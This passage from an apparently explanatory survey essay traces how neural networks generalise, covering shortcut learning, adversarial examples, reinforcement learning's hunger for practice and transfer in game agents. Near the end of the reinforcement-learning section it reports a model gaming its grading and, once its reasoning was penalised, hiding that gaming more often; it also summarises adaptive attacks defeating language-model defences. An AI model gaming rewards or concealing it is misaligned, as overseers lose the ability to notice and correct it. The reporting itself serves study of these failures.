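Models can also learn to do the splitting that Zhou and colleagues had done for them. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) put a language model inside a program that keeps a long document out of the model's prompt. The model writes code to cut up the document and sends the pieces to other copies of itself. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the combined system handled tasks two to 64 times as long, and it improved more than the model without the program. Each copy gets a familiar kind of problem, even when the whole task is new. This is close to the hybrid of networks and programs that Marcus had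 asked for, although here the model learns how to divide the work.

Neural networks can therefore recombine what they have learned. But they often fail to find the general rule when they are trained only on final answers, from examples that leave out many ways of combining the parts, and making them larger does not reliably fix this. Lake and Baroni found something similar in recurrent networks in 2017, and the finding now applies to Transformers as well.

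## Were networks learning the task or a shortcut?

A network that misses the general rule may have found a different rule that also fits its examples, as Marcus's network did when it put a 0 at the end of every number. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position.

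A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A test set from the same pool cannot expose it, because the feature predicts the answers there too. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

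Researchers looked for shortcuts by changing the test in ways that should not matter to anyone who knows the task. Some changes could happen by accident in ordinary use, while others were designed to make a network fail. Networks have improved much more on the accidental changes than on the deliberate ones.

### New photographs of familiar things

In the mildest test, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), researchers collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the original ImageNet photographs and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, with the best network dropping from 83 to 72 per cent.

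Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had gathered, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. If the drop had come from years of tuning networks to the old test pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The progress on ImageNet was therefore real, but the scores depended heavily on how people had chosen the pictures.

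*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, changed much more. They asked people to photograph objects in their homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. A chair that ImageNet would mostly show upright in a typical setting might be lying on its side in ObjectNet. On the 113 categories the two share, the networks' performance dropped by 40 to 45 per cent. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet networks learn from pictures of individual objects, so other things in the ObjectNet scenes may have caused some of the drop.

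### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested for one particular shortcut. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

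shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks' scores ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet. All four had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise both the cat and the elephant skin.

Texture alone is often enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. To remove this shortcut, researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The small-patch network scored only 10 per cent on these. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training. It also coped better with almost every kind of distortion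 they tried, except blurring. The network's design therefore allowed it to learn shapes, but ordinary ImageNet training did not require it to.

### Matching words instead of reading

Language systems had a similar weakness. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about a passage from Wikipedia. They ended each passage with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one program correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered Jeff Dean.

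Across sixteen systems, the average score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. The drop was this large partly because the researchers tried up to five added sentences on each system and kept the most harmful. When they added one sentence picked at random instead, the systems averaged about 47. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 in the same test, so the added sentences did not confuse people much.

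In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the networks output "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. That rule gives the right answer if the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

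Their test, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs of sentences, and in half of them this rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. Four networks that had done well on an ordinary test were right less than 10 per cent of the time on most kinds of these misleading pairs, although guessing would give 50 per cent. One of them, Google's pretrained language model BERT, got wrong every pair in which two people had swapped roles, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

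McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, which contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a "not" only in the first sentence, so a network could treat them as a special case. BERT had done well on other tests that require telling the subject of a sentence from its object, so it seems to have had the grammatical information it needed but not used it here. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

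### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network fail, often so slightly that people notice no difference. The turtle that a network took for a rifle, on Marcus's list, was one of these. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that back-propagation also provides a quick way to make them. Instead of adjusting each weight to reduce the error, they worked out how each pixel affects the error and moved every pixel by a tiny step to increase it:

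altered picture = picture + ε × sign(∂E / ∂picture)

Here E is the error, ε is the size of the step, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel.

Such a small change can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 7. If the pixels move by the same amount in random directions, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by only 0.07. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces an example in which a step of 0.007 made a network label a picture of a panda as a "gibbon".

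A larger change to handwritten digits, which left them readable for people, made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its answers. After training on both normal and altered digits, a similar network misclassified only 17.9 per cent of the altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in simple classifiers with no hidden layers, so deep learning was not the cause. They argued that deep networks, unlike these simple classifiers, can at least represent a function that resists such changes.

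### Errors or real signals?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks given adversarial examples were responding to real patterns that people cannot see. Many researchers had regarded these examples as a kind of glitch.

In one experiment, researchers slightly altered every picture in a training set so that a network misclassified it. If the network classified an altered picture of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the new network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

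In a harder version, every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. Anything the network learned about the visible shape of a dog would then lower its score on the final test. It still scored 43.7 per cent, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. This would explain why an alteration made for one network often fools others, since networks learn similar patterns from similar data.

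The result is hard to explain if the alterations are only glitches, but Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The patterns may therefore help a network sort pictures into categories without revealing much about the objects in them.

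Geirhos and colleagues counted these patterns as shortcuts, along with grassy backgrounds for cows and the metal tokens on X-rays. That is reasonable if a shortcut is any feature people did not intend the network to use, but the practical risks differ. The token stops working when a hospital sends in scans from a new machine, while the invisible patterns keep working on ordinary pictures and cause trouble mainly when someone manipulates them. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that merely enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcuts. Much larger vision models soon provided a test of that claim.

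### What wider training did for vision

In 2021, OpenAI introduced *CLIP*, a network that had learned from pictures and captions on the internet instead of ImageNet's labels. In training, it had to pick the right piece of text for each picture out of 32,768. To classify a new picture, it compared the picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP matched a conventional network, ResNet-101, on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training pictures, and did far better than ResNet-101 on different kinds of pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) described ViT-22B, a much larger network from Google that improved on CLIP when paired with a text model.

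| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet as Recht and colleagues rebuilt it | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 96.0% |
| Photographs that had fooled an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.2% | 90.1% |

These gains rule out the idea that neural networks can recognise objects only in typical poses and settings. They also continued after ImageNet scores had levelled off. In a test that added a simple classifier to each network, ViT-22B scored 89.5 per cent on ImageNet, barely above the 89.3 per cent of Google's previous largest vision model, but on ObjectNet it scored 74.3 per cent, up from 71.5.

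OpenAI suspected that earlier networks had "cheated" by learning the peculiarities of one benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven collections of changed pictures did not improve. The gain evidently came from features that helped only on ImageNet.

It is less clear how far the newer networks generalise, because pictures that were new to an ImageNet network may be familiar to CLIP. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training pictures rather than the captions. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained similar networks on collections without drawings and other renditions, and much of the skill with such pictures disappeared. CLIP itself did badly on some very simple images, recognising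 only 88 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75 per cent for people. Much of the progress therefore came from training data that covered more of the possible cases, as Chollet's argument about dense samples implies, though he underestimated how much of the visual world a dataset could cover.

Large models do not automatically prefer shape to texture. ViT-22B reached a shape bias of 87 per cent, then the highest recorded for a vision model. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that combine vision with language and found no clear relation between shape bias and the size of the language model. GPT-4V, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, had one of the lowest scores. The measure is also imperfect. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposed texture in some test pictures contains outlines of the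 object that supplied it, so an answer counted as texture may depend on shape.

Training still strongly affects whether a network relies on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mainly use texture, and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from imitating how human sight develops, with training sets of 1.5 million pictures or fewer.

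### Language models and irrelevant text

Pretraining on more text also weakened the word-matching shortcut that HANS had exposed. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that models with better pretraining learned more from the few training examples that contradicted a shortcut, but did as badly as other networks when such examples were too rare. In 2022, Chenglei Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few ordinary inference examples in its prompt, and it did nearly as well on HANS as on ordinary pairs. Unlike BERT, GPT-3 had not been trained at length on the thousands of lopsided examples that taught BERT the shortcut.

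Distracting sentences remained a problem for longer. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by 32 points for GPT-4o and by about 18 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The remark about size might also mislead a hurried student, so the comparison with people is less clear than in Jia and Liang's experiment.

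That excuse does not apply to a 2025 experiment by Meghana Rajeev and colleagues, in which adding an unrelated fact about how much cats sleep to mathematics problems more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for distractions that caused errors, so the experiment measures vulnerability to deliberate attack more than to ordinary irrelevant text.

Also in 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT changed the style of patients' messages to four language models, for example by adding typing errors or more emotional language, but kept the medical facts the same. The models became roughly 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves instead of seeking care. All these models are now well behind the best, but the results show that the problem persisted long after models could write fluently and pass difficult exams.

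### Deliberate attacks

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard networks to naturally occurring changes in images, but generally not to artificial distortions or adversarial examples. CLIP's ability to read text in images also created a new weakness. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found that a paper label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

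Specialised training has slowly made networks harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a leading defence from 2017 classified about 44 per cent of pictures correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 74 per cent in 2024, by which time the best networks classified nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. They predicted that more computing would eventually raise the figure to about 90 per cent, but that the amount needed would be impractical. People also reach only about 90 per cent on such pictures, because some alterations change what the picture seems to show. In 2024, networks were still about 16 points behind people, on pictures far simpler than ImageNet's.

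Defences often look better than they are, because their designers test them against attacks that do not adapt to them. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences for language models. The designers had reported that most of these defences stopped almost every attack. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

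## Why did reinforcement learning need so much practice, and did that change?

Programs trained by reinforcement learning also take shortcuts, but in 2018 their most obvious weakness was how slowly they learned. They needed far more practice at an Atari game than a person does, and sometimes they learned nothing.

### One number at a time

Reinforcement learning repeats a loop. At each step the network gives every available action a probability, the program picks one, and a reward comes back. The reward is a single number, and it is often zero. Training aims to increase the total of future rewards, usually in this form:

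return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. Programs that play Atari games usually choose an action every fourth frame, so 100 steps last less than seven seconds.

Unlike a label, a reward doesn't show which actions helped or what would have worked better. If a program wins a game of 100 moves, the simplest training rule makes all its moves more likely, including the blunders. Suppose one move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. It takes about 20,000 games with the move, and as many without it, to distinguish the difference clearly from luck. Practical methods reduce this noise by estimating how good each situation is, but they must learn those estimates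 from the same rewards.

The program also starts out knowing nothing. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* compares this to learning your first board game from a friend who lists the valid moves but won't explain what they mean or how the scoring works.

### A practitioner's complaint

Irpan, a Google Brain researcher who used reinforcement learning on robots, wrote the best-known account of these problems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He said that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought he was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

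He began with the amount of practice the programs needed. Rainbow, DeepMind's best Atari program of 2017, needed about 18 million frames of each game before its median score across 57 games matched a human player's. That is 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within minutes. An earlier program had needed 70 million frames, and DeepMind's original Atari program did not reach that score even after 200 million.

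Older methods often did better. A standard search through possible moves easily beat the original Atari program. A controller running on a 2012 computer, which planned its movements as it went, made simulated robots move about as well as ones DeepMind had trained for 6,400 processor-hours. Irpan admitted the comparison was unfair, because the planning methods could consult a perfect simulator, but he thought someone who just wants a working robot wouldn't care.

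Rewards were hard to design. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used, the program could score more points by collecting power-ups over and over than by finishing the race. In a project to stack Lego bricks, the reward for lifting a brick depended on the height of its underside, so one program tipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Rewarding only a finished stack would prevent this, but an untrained program might then never earn a reward and have nothing to learn from.

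Irpan thought such gaming was less common than another failure, in which a program settles for a poor method because it stops exploring too soon. One simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for forward speed, learned to move along on its back. He guessed that it had first learned that falling forward was better than standing still, and then that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip. By then, he thought, wriggling forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running.

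Training was also unreliable. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest tests in the field, changing only the random numbers it started from. Three runs failed, yet a method with that failure rate counted as working at the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that runs differing only in their random numbers could form two groups of five whose averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. Multiplying every reward by a constant or using another programmer's version of the same algorithm could also change the outcome. Many papers reported five runs or fewer, so some of their reported improvements may have been luck.

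All this was a complaint about cost and reliability. Irpan saw "no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time", and he wanted more people to join the field. He listed several things that might help:

- faster hardware, which would make inefficiency matter less
- extra learning signals, for instance from side tasks
- learned models of the environment, which a program could use to plan or practise
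- reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step", after some faster kind of training
- rewards learned from human demonstrations or ratings
- experience from earlier tasks, or good starting assumptions about new ones
- harder and more varied environments, which would leave less room for narrow tricks
- settling for solutions that are imperfect but better than a person's

### Thousands of years of play

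OpenAI met the need for practice mainly with hardware. Its program OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, by playing against itself. When OpenAI announced it in June 2018, it was playing 180 years' worth of games a day. It lost to professionals that August, after about 10,000 years of practice. In April 2019, after about 45,000 years, it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute.

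A professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played for a little over one year, so the program had about 40,000 times as much practice. OpenAI also raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, so a reward lost half its value over five minutes of play instead of 46 seconds. This matters in a game that often lasts 45 minutes.

The contest was simpler than ordinary Dota because OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. Irpan (2019) calculated that this left about 9.8 million possible line-ups, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all, so the program did not have to learn how to pick a team.

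DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to imitate people from almost a million recorded games before it began reinforcement learning. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself then took it above 99.8 per cent in 2019. In an early version of the league, each program played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II.

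Hardware could therefore make up for slow learning in games far more complicated than Atari's, but a factory robot cannot practise for 200 years. Irpan (2024) wrote that self-play turned computing power into data, but usually only in game-like settings with a clear reward, where a program could restart easily and play faster than real time.

### Learning how the game works

In 2018, Irpan described learning a model of the environment as something "everyone wants to do" but few people knew how, especially from images. DeepMind's MuZero changed that in 2019. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next list. A third estimates which moves are promising and how the game will go. Together, these parts let MuZero look several moves ahead without being given the rules. It matched or beat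 AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and it set a record on Atari.

MuZero still needed a lot of practice. Its Atari record took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. For each board game, DeepMind used 16 specialised chips for training and 1,000 for self-play.

The amount of practice needed fell most in 2021 with EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Berkeley built from MuZero. After about two hours of play per game, about as long as DeepMind's human tester had practised, its median score was 109 per cent of the human score. It used 400,000 frames, 45 times fewer than the 18 million Rainbow had needed.

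An extra learning signal helped EfficientZero most. MuZero learned its model from rewards, moves and results. EfficientZero also learned to predict its own internal representation of the next screen, so it could learn from every frame, even when the reward was zero. This approach combined two of Irpan's suggestions and worked within four years of his proposing them.

The comparison somewhat favours EfficientZero. Its test covered only 26 games, which earlier researchers had chosen because existing methods could already make progress on them. EfficientZero still scored far below the human score on some of them.

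Researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning had become reliable. In 2020, Tessler answered Irpan in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*. His standard was whether training succeeds consistently instead of failing with unlucky random numbers, and he thought the field had met it. But his own experiments showed that results still depended heavily on tuning. One algorithm had failed completely at controlling a simulated humanoid in published results, but a little tuning made it competitive with the best. A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 suited one simulated robot and was wrong for another. *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning* also calls the algorithms "finicky". It estimates that bad settings might make ordinary deep learning three or ten times slower, but reinforcement learning 100 times slower, if it learns at all.

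DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, was the best answer to this complaint. It learns a model of its environment and trains on sequences of events that the model predicts. It did well on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and controlling simulated robots, using the same settings for every task. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Collecting diamonds requires finding materials and making tools in the right order. Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break and gave each copy of the program 100 million steps, about 58 days of play, while experienced players need 20 or 30 minutes to collect a diamond.

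### Finding the first reward

A better model helps little if a program never finds a reward to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A program moving at random almost never does this, and DeepMind's original program scored zero. Irpan doubted that anyone would soon find an exploration method that worked everywhere.

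Later in 2018, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber announced Go-Explore. Many earlier programs had received a bonus for reaching new places, but they could lose track of a promising place before exploring beyond it. Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 4,750 for DeepMind's human tester. The first version returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot can't do in the real world. A version published in 2021 could also return by playing its way there.

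DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the human tester on all 57 Atari games. It trains a family of strategies, some of which explore more than others, and learns which of them to use as training goes on. It needed almost 80 billion frames on the hardest game, or about 42 years of play. Two years later another DeepMind team reached the same standard with 390 million frames, or 75 days.

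A single program could now solve exploration on Atari, which had seemed a stubborn problem, though it needed much more practice than EfficientZero did on its easier games. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) wrote that deep reinforcement learning had improved "a little faster" than he expected, while transfer between tasks had been slower.

Irpan was less impressed by OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in simulation and then manipulated a real one. OpenAI had varied the simulations widely, much as he had suggested in 2018, but he pointed out that people had spent about a year finding out which variations were worth adding.

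### Starting from a network that already knows something

The most important suggestion turned out to be using reinforcement learning only as the last stage of training. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with four options, and only one sequence earns a reward. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A network that already gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, so it has successes to learn from almost immediately.

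Large language models provided such a network. In 2022, OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used that network's predictions as the reward. This taught the model to follow instructions, while a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the text it had originally learned to write. The method also drew on Irpan's suggestion about learned rewards.

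In January 2024 he wrote, "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it." He had always told critics that learning from scratch was "insane" but a useful way to compare algorithms. Now colleagues told him that almost any algorithm would do if the human ratings were good. He also found it hard to justify searching for a better algorithm when the same computing power could go into more pretraining.

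Reinforcement learning became much more important later that year with reasoning models, which practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits these models with a "massive step" in performance. Irpan (2018) quoted Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, as writing that reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". By December 2025, Karpathy was calling it the major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

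Much of the practice has therefore moved to an earlier stage, where a network trains on trillions of words and gets a signal from each one. The reward in reinforcement learning is no more informative than before. A model that writes thousands of words to solve a problem may still be told only whether its final answer was right.

### Rewards that still go wrong

A pretrained network is also better equipped to find loopholes. Irpan (2024), who had moved to an AI safety team, called reinforcement learning and search "uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal". He suspected that training from human ratings had gone fairly well because a penalty kept models close to human text. He guessed that a system trained mostly on human examples would be five to 50 times more likely to do what people intended than an equally capable one trained mostly by reinforcement learning. Irpan (2026) later wrote of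 AI generally that "model misbehavior does not feel handled".

Leading models still game their rewards. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's new model had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. They also described a separate training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

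Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any product. During it, the model's use of words associated with gaming the reward fell by 61 per cent, while signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of gaming cases in which the model didn't mention what it was doing rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grading did not cover the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google's engineers were losing one of their main ways of noticing gaming, whereas anyone watching the boat race could see what had gone wrong.

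## Did game-playing agents learn anything that carried over to new games?

An agent is a program that acts in an environment such as a game. An agent that needs years of practice would be much more useful if that practice also helped it play new games. In 2018, critics doubted that it helped even with a slightly different version of the same game. Researchers usually trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on that same game, which starts almost the same way every time. A high score could therefore mean that the agent had learned to play, or only that it had memorised a series of moves that worked.

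### Moving the paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Marcus's remark about an agent that failed when the paddle's height changed is based on an experiment at the company Vicarious. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained an agent on the standard game with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method from DeepMind, then tested it on altered versions without further training.

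They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect about objects, such as what happens to a ball when it meets a paddle. To choose a move, the system works backwards from a reward to the actions that would bring it about. The rules stay true when someone moves the paddle, so the system can simply make a new plan. The average scores were:

| Version of Breakout | A3C | A3C with object labels | Schema Network |
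|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target bricks that move when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The comparison has two weaknesses. The Schema Network received every object already identified, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects. A3C had trained on the standard game for only 200,000 frames, and Kansky and colleagues gave no score for it there. Some of its low scores may therefore show that it had not yet learned Breakout well.

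Another of their tests is more convincing, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Hitting bricks of some colours earned a point, and hitting others lost one. During training the colours were mixed at random, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side, while A3C showed no preference.

### Strangers at laser tag

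A new opponent can hurt an agent's performance as much as a new layout. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents at a simple form of laser tag, in which hitting the other player twice earns a point. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random numbers it started from, and then matched agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the new pairs' combined score was 34 per cent lower than that of pairs that had trained together, and on the largest map it was 72 per cent lower.

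Each agent had evidently adapted to the habits of one other player. In two games where the other player hardly mattered, collecting apples and walking to a destination, the loss was about 2 per cent or less. Lanctot and colleagues then used the same learning algorithm to train agents against a mixture of players with different strategies. This cut the loss to about 6 per cent on the smallest map and 15 per cent on the largest.

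### How many levels are enough?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) measured how much variety an agent needs in training to play new levels of a game. It introduced CoinRun, a game where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want and keep some for testing. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, but some repeated the same hundred levels while others saw thousands.

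| Levels in training | Training levels solved, larger network | New levels solved, larger network | New levels solved, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 88% |

Agents trained on 100 levels had partly memorised them, but when trained on 16,000, the larger network did as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. In a maze game, agents needed about 64,000 training mazes to do as well on new mazes as on those they had trained on.

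A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents had to train on up to 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels, and larger networks again did better. The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, much like the sequence in an Atari game. In most of the games, these agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

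It was therefore fair to say that agents trained on a fixed game memorised it. But the same algorithm learned a more general skill once memorising stopped working, so memorising was not inherent to the method. Still, people don't need thousands of levels to understand a platform game, and new levels from the same generator differ only mildly from the training levels.

Even when agents trained on thousands of CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the far right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere and found that trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

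### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

DeepMind's best evidence of generality was AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. They also stopped exploiting the rotational symmetry of the Go board, as their earlier Go program had done, because rotating a chess position changes its meaning.

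AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, and then played it 100 times without losing. Stockfish used knowledge that experts had refined over decades. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong.

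Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus disagreed, because engineers had given it the rules, the layout of the board, convolution and a search through possible moves, none of which it had learned from experience. He thought DeepMind's older Atari agent, which started with pixels, a score and a joystick, came closer to a blank slate. He also suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried that agent on Go and failed. In his view, AlphaZero was a hybrid of the kind he had been recommending, and its success showed "the power of building in the right stuff".

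Marcus also saw no evidence that AlphaZero could transfer anything between games. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), called it "a single system that taught itself from scratch". The algorithm was the same for every game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned. Marcus thought AlphaZero might even need to start again to play Go on a board of another size, or to play with the aim of losing.

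Later programs needed less built-in knowledge. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which was not given the games' rules and used the same design for board games and Atari. It still had a built-in search, and DeepMind trained it separately on each game. KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, solved the problem of board sizes more simply. Its developer trained one network on boards of many sizes, so it can play on all of them.

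### Generating the games as well

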